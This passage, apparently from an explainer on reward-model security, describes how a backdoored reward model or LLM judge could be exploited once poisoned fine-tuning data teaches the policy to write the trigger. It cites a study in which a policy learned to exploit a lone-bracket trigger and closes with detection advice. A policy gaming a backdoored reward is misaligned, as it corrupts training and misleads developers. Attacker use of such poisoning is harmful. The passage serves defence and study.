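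Under the exposure formula, a backdoor has no effect on the rewards if the policy never writes the trigger, because exposure is then zero. An attacker would therefore also have to get the trigger into the policy's responses, for example through its fine-tuning data. A small share of planted examples might be enough. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, 40 planted examples out of 2,000 were enough for a policy to start exploiting the lone bracket by update 40.

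Developers need to know who trained a reward model or LLM judge and who could alter its data, and they can't learn this by testing its scores. They get another chance to catch a backdoor once training starts. A trigger that earns high rewards will become more common, so someone who regularly reads the highest-scoring responses may notice the same strange string recurring.
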